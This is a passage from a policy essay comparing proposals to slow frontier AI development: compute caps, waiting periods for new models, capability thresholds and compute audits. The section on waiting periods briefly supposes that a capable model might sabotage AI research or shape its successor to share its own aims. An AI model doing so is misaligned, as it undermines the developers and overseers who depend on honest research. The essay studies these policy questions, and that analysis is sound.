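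Unlike Formula One's limits on how engineers test their ideas, this rule would limit the ideas themselves. The MIRI researchers acknowledge that banning research is normally a mistake and that governments could misuse the power to track chips and scientists. They argue that the present race is more likely to end in tyranny, because it could leave a handful of people in control of superintelligence. This argument will be much less persuasive to someone who doubts that superintelligence is near.

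There is already some evidence that developers shift their effort when only large runs stop. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic is continuing smaller research while it delays the main training of its next model, and Amodei expects that work to make up for part of the lost time.

### A share of each developer's compute

The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and scenarios about AI, would limit what developers do with their chips instead of how many they have. In August 2026 it suggested that American law might require each frontier developer to use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including training better models. For a temporary pause, the government could raise the customers' share to 100%.

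Under this proposal, developers would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with a few exceptions. A regulator would struggle to decide whether a given experiment makes a model safer or just more capable, and many experiments do both. The publication rule would remove the need to decide, because a company has little reason to use a quarter of its chips on discoveries that it must immediately give to its rivals.

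These shares are far from current practice. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At most 27% of this served paying customers, up to another 7% provided free access, and at least 66% went to training, research and internal use. To comply, Anthropic would have to double the customers' share. Customers would probably use much of the increase, since Anthropic told investors that they consistently wanted more compute than the company had. The chips would keep earning money, so this kind of limit would hurt the company much less than leaving them idle.

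In November Dean and Larsen, who had worked on the August proposal, published a simpler version. Developers would report how they used their compute, an independent auditor would check the reports, and from January 2027 each developer could use no more than 15% of its compute for capabilities R&D. They estimate that this would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year.

Dean and Larsen deliberately define capabilities R&D broadly. It includes training more capable models, experiments on algorithms and data, and any use of AI inside the company to help with these. Work that improves both safety and capability counts in full. So does compute that serves a customer if the developer later trains on the conversation. In their example, capabilities R&D falls from 66% to 20% of the company's compute, a milder cut than the proposed cap. Conversations that are later used for training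 take up 2% of compute at the start. The customers' share rises from 19% to 51%, and the shares for non-capabilities research and for detecting misuse each rise from 4% to 11%. Dean and Larsen say they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

A percentage cap doesn't limit the total compute a developer can use on capabilities. A developer with the equivalent of a million H100s that uses 660,000 of them on capabilities would have to cut this to 150,000 under the 15% cap. If it later had four million, it could use 600,000, almost as many as before the cap. UEFA's squad-cost ratio has the same weakness. The AI Futures Project's August plan partly addresses this by having the government measure how capable models are becoming and adjust the shares.

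A percentage cap also favours companies with many customers, much as UEFA's rule favours Real Madrid. Unless the rule exempted small developers, a new company with 10,000 chips and nothing to sell yet could use only 1,500 of them to build its first product. It would have to rent out the others, leave them idle or use them for safety research.

### Allowances that developers can trade

Governments often limit pollution by issuing a fixed number of permits and letting companies trade them. Bornstein and Bedi propose a similar system to reduce the computing that companies use to run AI models. They want to reduce emissions and help academics and small companies compete, but don't aim to slow the growth of capabilities.

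They describe two common ways of giving out free permits. The simpler one, known as grandfathering, starts from what each company used in the past:

allowance = reduction factor × past use

If each company's allowance is 0.9 times its past use, a company that used 100 units gets 90 and one that used 10 gets 9. If the small company learns to do its work with 6 units, it can sell the other 3. Basing allowances on past use preserves companies' relative positions, as the Washington treaty roughly did, and rewards companies that used a lot before the rules began.

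The alternative, benchmarking, sets a company's allowance by multiplying its current output by a standard amount of pollution per unit. For AI, the unit might be an answered question. Efficient companies do well under this method, but it doesn't cap total allowances, because a company that answers twice as many questions gets twice the allowance.

Tradable permits suit pollution because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. The effect of compute also depends on how concentrated it is. Ten companies that each hold permits for 10^24 FLOP can train ten modest models, but if one of them buys all the permits, it can train a much stronger one. A government that wanted to slow the AI race would therefore need to limit the compute used in each training run, in addition to issuing permits.

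Dean and Larsen want developers to move chips from research to customers, whereas Bornstein and Bedi want them to serve customers with fewer chips. If a developer needed fewer chips for customers and nothing restricted its research, it could use the spare chips for training. Bornstein and Bedi think the Chinese developer DeepSeek became so efficient partly because American export controls limited its access to the best chips. That is encouraging for anyone who wants cheaper AI, but it also suggests that a cap on chips pushes developers towards better algorithms.

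They also mention a deposit that a developer would pay before training a model and get back with interest if the model caused no safety problems within a set period. This would make caution profitable without limiting compute, but it would be little use against a disaster that killed everyone, since nobody would be left to claim the deposit.

### A limit on dollars

None of these proposals caps spending in dollars, although sports have used spending limits for years. A dollar cap would treat developers unequally because some pay much more than others for the same computing power.

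Bornstein and Bedi value an H100 at $30,000. Suppose a chip of equal speed costs $10,000 to manufacture, and the rest of the price covers the supplier's design work and profit. If the law limits each developer to $3 billion a year for chips, a developer that buys from the supplier gets 100,000, while a rival that manufactures its own gets 300,000. The rival must also pay chip designers, but if they cost $1 billion a year, it can still make 200,000 chips. It would lose its advantage only if the designers cost at least $2 billion a year.

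The FIA solved a similar problem by making teams count parts from related companies at fair value. A regulator could likewise count every chip a company makes for itself as $30,000. Fair value is easy to set if the company also sells the chip to others and hard if no outsider can buy it. Google's TPUs fall in between, since Google uses them itself and Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic leases them. They have a price, but it comes from a private deal between two competitors.

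A quantity cap avoids this difficulty, because 100,000 chips of equal speed count the same whoever made them. It also loosens more slowly than a spending cap. The performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI figures in Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*. At that rate, a fixed cap of $3 billion would allow 2.2 times as much computing power after two years. To keep computing power constant, the government would have to cut the cap by a third every year, and developers would probably oppose each cut.

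### Making new models wait

Some proposals limit how quickly AI can help build more AI. Amodei opposes a full pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and because he expects great benefits from AI and thinks developers can build it safely. But he also thinks models may soon be able to build their successors without human involvement, and he considers it dangerous for any company to let them do so.

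This is why he wants Congress to require the wait of 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend it, and safety research would be exempt. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he wants people to have time to study each model first, and that he compares the rule to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away. According to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), Congress may be more willing to act after January, when Democrats take control of both houses.

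The comparison with a control rod is a good one because the wait has little effect on a slow process and a large effect on a fast one. If people need six months to build each generation of models, a 90-day wait extends this to nine months at most, and probably much less, since they can keep working with the previous model. If an AI could build its successor in ten days, the same wait would reduce the number of generations a year from about 36 to fewer than four. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would still allow about 15.

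The AI Futures Project suggests a longer delay, under which developers could do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Another reason it gives for waiting is that a sufficiently capable model might sabotage the research or shape the next model to share its aims, and the rule would postpone its chance to do so.

A waiting period leaves developers free to buy any number of chips and train models of any size. Its effect also depends on which work is exempt as safety work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides this for itself under its 14-day rule. A law would need someone else to decide. The AI Futures Project's idea of making exempt safety work public would also help, since companies would have less reason to disguise ordinary research as safety work.

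### Limiting capability directly

A government could cap what models can do without regulating how developers build them. The post *AI breakout time: a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause* mentions several versions: freezing every company at its present level, letting those behind catch up with the leader but go no further, or banning everything above a level that the government considers dangerous. Freezing each company separately would preserve the leader's advantage, as Formula One's engine freezes did. Letting the others catch up would remove that advantage, which the leader would probably dislike.

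Under Amodei's proposal, the authorities could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He prefers such thresholds to limits on computing power, which fits his reasons for opposing a pause. A developer that improved its safeguards could continue, whereas MIRI's ban would stop it at 10^24 FLOP however careful it was. Capability thresholds also cover gains from better algorithms.

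OpenAI proposes similar limits on superintelligence. They could rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. OpenAI would focus the first threshold on whether people can still monitor the model, because monitoring has become harder as models have improved.

The thresholds need a unit, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next, and

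perplexity = 1 ÷ the geometric mean of those probabilities

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, while a better model that gives each one a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Because better models have lower perplexity, a cap on performance would set the minimum perplexity that developers' models could have.

thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out two serious weaknesses in perplexity as a measure. First, scores depend on how a developer divides text into tokens. Suppose a model gives the word "racetrack" a probability of 1/16. If the word is a single token, its perplexity is 16. If the developer splits it into "race" and "track" and the model gives each a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, although the model predicts the whole word just as well. Second, even if a regulator corrected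 for this by scoring whole words or characters, differences in training data would still make companies hard to compare.

The second is harder to correct. Perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's published scores show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and was far better at difficult problems. Nearly all of that progress came from later stages of training and from letting models reason for longer. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 might have allowed all of that progress.

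Even so, thezvi quotes a member of METR, which evaluates AI models, who thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because so much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. A regulator might reasonably use both, using FLOP as a warning before a training run and testing capabilities during and after it.

The AI Futures Project would ideally go further and regulate risk itself. Outside assessors would estimate how dangerous each company's work was, and the law might require each company to keep its risk of causing an existential catastrophe below 1% a month. A company at that limit every month would have a risk of about 11% over a year, so the limit is less strict than it sounds. The larger problem is that nobody can measure such a risk nearly as precisely as they can count chips. The AI Futures Project concedes that this system would need more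 preparation and be more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

### Choosing between them

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has doubts about slowing AI at all. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan argue that the benefits of AI are too large to delay lightly, but that the government should prepare in case automated AI research turns out to be dangerous. Their sequel with colleagues, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, says that if pacing becomes necessary, the government should first define when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Once a developer passed that point, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety or spreading existing AI more widely.

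| What the rule limits | Who proposes it | Level | What stays free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in one training run | Scher and colleagues | Monitoring from 10^22 FLOP, ban above 10^24 | Use of existing models |
| Chips outside monitored sites | Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | Small-scale computing |
| Compute for purposes other than customers and open safety work | AI Futures Project | 5%, after minimums of 70% and 25% | Total compute |
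| Compute for capabilities R&D | Dean and Larsen | 15% | Total compute, better algorithms |
| Computing for running models, with tradable permits | Bornstein and Bedi | Depends on past use or output | Who uses the compute |
| Dollars spent | None of these groups | None proposed | Cheaper chips, better algorithms |
| Use of new models in AI research | Amodei; AI Futures Project | 60 to 90 days; about nine months | Chips, training runs, older models |
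| Capability without matching safeguards | Amodei; OpenAI | Rises as safeguards improve | All inputs |
| The riskiest automated research | Fist and colleagues | A risk threshold, not yet defined | Other research |

Some of these rules could be adopted in sequence. Dean and Larsen think their cap would probably not be enough to prevent a disaster, and they would use the year it gains to prepare a stricter system, such as MIRI's.

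Fist and colleagues give five criteria for an acceptable intervention. It should affect only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and it should not slow the spread of existing AI. It should have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger never appears. It should not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. It should not create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

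MIRI's treaty fails at least the first and third criteria, since it would stop many harmless models and would impose large losses if superintelligence were far away. The AI Futures Project's shares do well on the second because they push chips towards customers, but they restrict safe improvements along with dangerous ones. A waiting period does best on the third. If AI contributes little to AI research, developers lose little by waiting to use it, and the rule imposes large losses only when the danger it addresses is real.

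Laws meet the fourth criterion better than promises do. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to Anthropic, so a less careful rival gains from it. A rule for every American developer removes that problem inside the United States.

The last criterion counts against thresholds that depend on judgement. Brivael Le Pogam, who runs an AI video company, argued in a post reported by Freedom Bunker that the regulator was the weakest point in Amodei's plan and that large companies with armies of lawyers would end up writing the rules. He has a business interest in light regulation, but Formula One's experience suggests that he has a point about lawyers. Officials have far more discretion when they judge whether a company's safeguards have kept up with its model than when they count FLOP against a threshold set in law, and every developer will want to influence that judgement.

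## Would a compute cap slow the growth of AI capabilities?

A compute cap limits physical compute, but algorithmic efficiency can keep growing, so the cap slows AI only to the extent that better algorithms can't substitute for more chips. If a law limits every training run to 10^25 FLOP and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after two years a run at the limit will produce a model that would take 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train today.

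| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute under a frozen cap after two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times | 27 times |
| 6 times | 36 times | 216 times |
| 60 times | 3,600 times | 216,000 times |

The compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls each year, but published estimates of the rate vary widely. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the yearly reduction at a factor of between 3 and 60, while *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts it at about 3.5. The answer probably depends a good deal on what counts as the same level of capability. If a regulator relied on the lowest estimate and it was wrong, the cap could become nearly ineffective within two years.

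A frozen cap would still slow progress, because developers without one keep adding chips. Epoch AI estimated in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) that OpenAI's compute was growing about 2.2 times a year. If efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows 6.6 times a year without a cap and 3 times with one, so a capped developer would need about 3.4 years to make the progress an uncapped one makes in two. If efficiency grows six times a year, the capped developer would need only 2.9 years. Epoch AI also expected compute growth to slow without any law, since each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and using it, and in that case a cap would reduce growth by less.

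All these figures assume that researchers with a frozen supply of chips would improve their algorithms as quickly as researchers with a growing one.

### How much computing a new idea takes

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested that assumption on 36 innovations used in the first stage of training for two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he went back to the original paper, added up the compute used to train every model in it, and noted how powerful the researchers' hardware was.

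Some famous ideas took little compute to test. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight chips. A single H100 working at 40% of its peak speed could repeat them in 28 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be checked without training a whole model. Testing them could still require a lot of hardware. Researchers tested ZeRO, which spreads a model's training over many chips, on the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

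Barnett then asked how many of the 36 would have been possible under various caps. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100s. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips probably won't slow it much in rival countries either.

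The study probably understates how much computing the research needed. It counts only published experiments, and researchers don't usually publish the failures that came first. It also leaves out later work to confirm that an idea still helps in a much larger model. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would have planned their experiments more carefully, so they might have managed with less than they used.

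Compute requirements are also rising. Among innovations that used more than a negligible amount of compute, the total compute used grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If that continues to 2028, the median innovation will use 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level could rule out about half of such innovations, though it would be 10 to 100 times lower than the compute developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

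Counting innovations also gives each one equal weight. If half of the innovations could still be developed under a cap but the other half provide 90% of the efficiency gain, the cap would slow progress a great deal. Barnett suggests measuring each innovation's value as a next step.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Some methods may look useless in small experiments but save compute in large ones. Suppose a new method saves nothing in a run of 10^20 FLOP, but halves the compute needed for a run of 10^23 FLOP and cuts it by 80% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Researchers limited to 10^20 FLOP would reasonably discard it. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's Anson Ho for the related point that there is little reason to expect developers with few chips to find better algorithms faster than those with many.

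*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models algorithmic progress as depending entirely on compute growth. It measures capability by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. From this the paper derives that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of time horizons. As partial support, it finds that within both the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, time horizon rises with training compute in much the same way.

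A compute cap could slow progress if improvements become harder to find, so that researchers need more and more experiments to keep up a steady pace. Suppose compute for experiments has grown 2.2-fold a year while efficiency has tripled each year. If progress depends only on experiments, each tripling has needed 2.2 times as much experimenting as the one before. Once compute stops growing, the next tripling would take about a year and a half, and the one after that more than three years. Efficiency would then rise 3.7-fold in two years instead of 9-fold, and 5.4-fold in three years instead of 27-fold.

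A weakness of the derivation is that many things grew steadily over those six years, including the number of researchers, so we can't tell from this period which of them mattered.

### Can researchers replace chips?

A compute cap would probably slow a developer down as well as raise its costs, because hiring more people would be a poor substitute for the lost compute. Forecasters who interviewed and surveyed AI researchers estimate that ten times as much compute for experiments would raise research output about 2.5 times, while a hundred times as many people writing code would only double it. By these estimates, a developer that cut its research compute from 66% of its chips to 15% would need about fifty times as many programmers to make up for the loss.

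A company might be able to run more AI programmers than it could hire good human ones. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a shortage of compute the best objection to the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself without more hardware, but argues that the shortage wouldn't stop the process until its late stages. However, AI programmers also need chips, and under Dean and Larsen's proposal those chips count towards the 15% cap, so a developer has to choose between running more AI programmers and running more experiments. A cap on the size of a training run would let it do both.

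There is now some evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. In November METR published a study based on unusually deep access to Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes a passage in which METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. This counts against the theory that progress simply follows compute.

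METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't check it.

OpenAI's figures also show an acceleration, but the company explains it differently. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports the log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of 13 OpenAI models on text from the company's own code. This error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives GPT-4 a score of about 0.91 and reports that powerful new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared once scores dropped below 0.8. A drop from 0.91 to 0.8 would take five years at the old rate and less than nine months at the new one. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research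 and compute, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

If both accounts are right, a cap would probably have slowed OpenAI's gains more than Anthropic's. Each account relies on one company's private measurements, and neither company has tried doing its research with a quarter of its chips.

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, doubts that AI can keep accelerating its own progress. He estimated in September that the feedback from better AI to faster research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He also saw no sign yet that progress was speeding up, but that claim is harder to defend after METR's study. He could still be right that each further improvement is harder to achieve than the last.

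### Would a 15% cap buy a year?

Dean and Larsen's estimate of a one-year delay concerns an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves AI so quickly that each advance speeds up the next.

A short calculation shows what such a delay requires. Going from the 66% in their example to 15% leaves a company with 4.4 times less compute for capabilities R&D. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Ten to the power 0.7 is about five, so

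slowdown ≈ (cut in compute)^0.7 = 4.4^0.7 ≈ 2.8

An explosion that would have taken six months then takes about 17, a delay of 11 months. The estimate of a year is therefore reasonable if the explosion would otherwise last six or seven months, but the result changes a lot with either assumption.

| Length without a cap | Delay if a tenfold cut slows progress 3.5 times | 5 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
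| 3 months | 4 months | 5 months | 8 months |
| 6 months | 7 months | 11 months | 17 months |
| 12 months | 15 months | 22 months | 34 months |

A compute cap would delay an intelligence explosion in proportion to how long the explosion would have taken without the cap, so the delay would be shortest in the fastest and most alarming case. If Naam is right that there will be no explosion, the cap would only slow ordinary progress.

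How strongly research depends on compute is also very uncertain. The AI Futures Project based its model's figure partly on a poll of AI researchers, who have little experience of losing most of their chips. If developers could keep finding better algorithms with few experiments, progress would slow by much less than 2.8 times. If they had nearly run out of algorithmic improvements, progress would depend on raw computing power and would slow by almost the full 4.4 times.

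The calculation also assumes that the explosion won't begin before the cap starts in January 2027, that every frontier developer obeys, and that the cut falls equally on experiments, AI researchers and training. A company could do better by protecting whichever of these was most useful.

A cap takes effect at once, because experiments need chips from the first day. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare a cap with rules that make developers wait before using a new model for AI research. They find the cap about as good or slightly better on its own, but prefer to combine the two because waiting periods do more in the long run.

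### Computing after training

A cap on training compute doesn't limit the compute a model uses when it runs, which developers can also increase to improve its capabilities. Suppose a model solves a type of problem half the time and a computer can reliably check its answers. If its attempts are independent, at least one of two attempts will succeed 75% of the time, and at least one of five will succeed 97% of the time, without any further training. This works well for mathematical proofs and computer code, which a computer can often check, and less well for deciding whether a business plan is good.

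According to Barnett's later paper, training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running a copy takes only a few. A company that stopped training could use the same chips to run thousands of copies and use them to develop better algorithms. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains a model that can automate AI research. After that, they would have to monitor even small clusters, which could run a copy. He also thinks that holding back AI progress for more than a few months would probably require limits on research, like those in MIRI's draft treaty.

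### Do smaller developers catch up?

A cap on the leaders matters less if other companies soon reach the same level. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether they do depends partly on the metric. It compares a leader that spends more on compute every year with a smaller developer whose spending stays the same. Both improve as chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, but the leader's effective compute grows faster.

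On any measure with an upper limit, such as a test marked out of 100, the gap eventually shrinks towards zero. Both developers approach full marks and the leader has nowhere further to go. On a measure without an upper limit, the gap can last forever or keep growing. (The dividing line is extremely low. A measure that rises only with the logarithm of the logarithm of compute already leaves a permanent gap.)

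The same two models can produce both results. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. Suppose both developers start with a model that fails 20% of its tasks, and effective compute grows fourfold a year for the smaller developer and eightfold for the leader.

| Years | Smaller developer's score | Leader's score | Smaller developer's tasks per failure | Leader's tasks per failure |
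|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93.1% | 96.0% | 15 | 25 |
| 10 | 97.6% | 99.2% | 42 | 123 |
| 15 | 99.2% | 99.8% | 123 | 610 |

The gap in scores falls from about 3 percentage points to less than 1, while the leader's advantage in tasks per failure rises from 10 to nearly 500. After fifteen years, a customer who checks every answer will barely notice the difference, but it will matter a great deal to one who wants the model to work alone for a month. For dangerous capabilities that are useful even when someone has to check each answer, a cap on a few rich companies won't keep the models out of other hands for long. For those that require long unsupervised work, only those companies are likely to have the most dangerous models, so a cap on them would limit most of the danger.

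If a cap stops the leader's compute from growing while smaller developers continue to expand theirs, those developers catch up on every measure.

The usual objection to an American cap is that it wouldn't apply in China. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months, according to ChinaTalk, although the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute. That advantage alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese developers make up roughly half of it through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

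ChinaTalk expects restrictions on compute to shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. A rough check supports this. If American developers used 4.4 times less compute for capabilities and Chinese developers changed nothing, the American compute advantage would fall from 16 times to 3.6 times. If each doubling of the advantage is worth the same amount of time, the lead without distillation would drop from 13 months to six. If Chinese developers still closed half of that gap through distillation, three months would remain. Slower American progress would also leave them with less to copy. But three months is a small margin for such a rough estimate, and a government that feared losing the lead might not accept it.

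### Who is bound, and for how long

The United States already limits some of the compute its rivals can use. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes a 16 November rule that requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the computing power of about 760 H100s. Rented chips make up about a fifth of China's AI compute, but a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models. The rule could seriously affect the leading Chinese developers if the Commerce Department enforces it, which is uncertain. It would do little to stop small teams from inventing better algorithms, because most of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed far fewer than 760 H100s.

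A fixed limit on large training runs likewise constrains only the richest developers at first. It constrains them less as algorithms improve, and smaller companies may never reach it. To restrict the invention of algorithms directly, a government would need limits low enough to constrain universities and start-ups too. A cap on each large developer's research compute avoids this and still restricts the experiments most likely to need a lot of compute. This is much the same reason felipecalerof gives for preferring such a cap.

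If that cap is a percentage of total compute, it allows more research compute as the developer adds chips. With total compute growing 2.2 times a year, a 15% share provides as much research compute after slightly less than two years as the original 66% did. The developer is still behind where it would have been without the cap, but it is doing as much research as before, with better algorithms. To hold research compute at its level on the first day of the cap, a government would have to lower the percentage every year, to about 7% after one year and 3% after two.

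Ending a cap can also be dangerous. A developer that went from 15% back to 66% overnight would have 4.4 times as much research compute, and by the same formula its progress would become almost three times faster. Forethought raises this objection to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's longer-term scheme. Under Plan A, the United States and China would pause progress in AI software from about 2030 while continuing to build up compute. By 2033 the world would have about 100 times as much compute. If the agreement then collapsed, an intelligence explosion would run 25 times faster, so one that would have taken a year would take about two weeks.

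## How would anyone check that a cap is kept?

All these estimates assume that developers obey the cap. A developer that secretly exceeded it would gain on rivals that didn't, so each would want to know what the others were doing before it slowed down. Governments can't yet tell them much. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the European Union, the United States and Britain had all relied on developers' own compute figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

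*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that each developer regularly report how it used its compute and that an outside auditor check the report. The auditor would have to confirm that the compute it can see went where the developer claims and that the developer has no other compute. Lifland thinks that nearly every plan for slowing AI, short of switching off the chips, needs both checks. For example, a rule that makes developers wait before using a new model for research does little if the model can run on chips that nobody monitors.

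### From chip-hours to percentages

Dean and Larsen describe how a company could produce such a report. It would start by logging every job its chips do, with the hours used, the type of chip and the person or customer responsible. For research, the log would also include the code, the data and links to any further jobs or AI agents that the job started. For customers, it would record the model, the amount of text and whether the company will train on the conversation. Some customers don't allow the company to keep their conversations, so the auditor would have to classify that work without reading it.

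The company would then convert its chips to a common unit, such as the equivalent number of H100s. Suppose it uses 10,000 new chips for capabilities R&D and 100,000 H100s for everything else. If each new chip counts as 1.5 H100s, capabilities R&D takes 13% of its compute, which is within a 15% cap. If each counts as two, the share is 17% and the company has exceeded the cap. The company could honestly use either ratio, because a new chip might be twice as fast as an H100 at training but only 1.5 times as fast at answering questions. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish their ratios. The FIA will face the same problem when it allows GPUs in 2028.

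Next, people and AI classifiers would sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company would also estimate how much of its compute was idle because chips were spares, had broken down or had just arrived.

In Dean and Larsen's example, 64% of compute goes to capabilities R&D, 19% to serving customers, 4% to software that checks for misuse and 4% to other research, while 7% is idle. The remaining 2% serves customers whose conversations the company later trains on. Dean and Larsen count this as capabilities work too, which gives the 66% mentioned earlier. Capabilities work takes 66% of all the compute but 71% of the compute in use, so a law would have to specify whether the total includes idle chips.

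The company would publish its figures perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and a list of any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 of its non-capabilities projects, chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute reported as non-capabilities work went to capabilities work, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project about 96% of the time. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be about 45%, though it would rise to 91% over four reports with fresh samples. Somebody reading the description would still have to recognise that the project was capabilities work.

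### How accurate could an audit be?

Dean and Larsen don't think this basic procedure is good enough to verify a slowdown, because a real cap would give companies a strong reason to mislead the auditor. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even with that incentive. They projected this figure from their own analysis of how a report could go wrong and what would prevent it. Trial audits at several companies would be better evidence.

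A 6% error would matter a great deal if it meant 6% of a company's total compute. A developer that reported 15% might then be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. By the formula used earlier, a cut from 66% to 21% would slow research by a factor of 2.2 instead of 2.8. The delay to a six-month intelligence explosion would fall from about 11 months to about seven. A regulator that wanted to be sure of 15% would have to set the reported limit at 9%, which would penalize honest companies for the auditor's uncertainty.

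### What counts as capabilities work?

An auditor with decent records can count chip-hours, but classifying research requires judgement. For example, training a model to notice its own mistakes may make it both safer and more useful. Suppose a company spends 12% of its compute on research that plainly improves capabilities and 8% on mixed research of this kind. It meets a 15% cap on capabilities research if none of the mixed work counts, but its total rises to 16% if half counts and 20% if all of it does.

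Formula One had the same trouble with engineers who split their week between racing and other work, until the FIA began to count their whole salary in most cases. Dean and Larsen also count mixed research in full. The auditor then doesn't have to divide a project, but must still decide whether it benefits capabilities at all. The rule also gives companies a reason to drop safety research with useful side effects, or to claim that it has none. Dean and Larsen admit they can't define capabilities work precisely, but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as nothing outside it can improve capabilities much.

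The AI Futures Project points out that a company also knows far more about its own research than a regulator does, which is one reason it would make companies publish their safety research. It suggests starting with a minimum of about 5% of compute for safety research, so that little would go wrong even if all of that work actually improved capabilities, and raising the minimum to 25% once the system worked. Alternatively, auditors could estimate how much a company would gain by using its safety results in its main models, and adjust the required share accordingly.

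Software can help with the simpler task of telling AI training apart from other computing jobs. Ansari cites classifiers that did this with 95% accuracy, using signs such as power use and network traffic. But if only 5% of jobs are training runs and the classifier is wrong 5% of the time in either direction, half the jobs it flags as training will be something else. Nobody has systematically tested how well such classifiers work when the operator is trying to evade them. They also can't distinguish training meant to make a model safer from training meant to make it more capable.

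### Auditors, penalties and informers

The AI Futures Project wants auditors to have the same access as privileged employees. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators would give organisations such as METR ongoing access of this kind. These evaluators might also be able to check compute reports. Zvi notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has also agreed to some form of embedded evaluators.

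Private firms already do related work on exported chips. The professional services firm Alvarez & Marsal helped design and set up a controlled computing environment for G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. The firm's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) proposes making outside oversight a permanent part of the rules for deploying American AI abroad. The firm acknowledges that it has an interest in the matter. It leaves open who should accredit the overseers, how to prevent conflicts of interest and who should be liable for mistakes.

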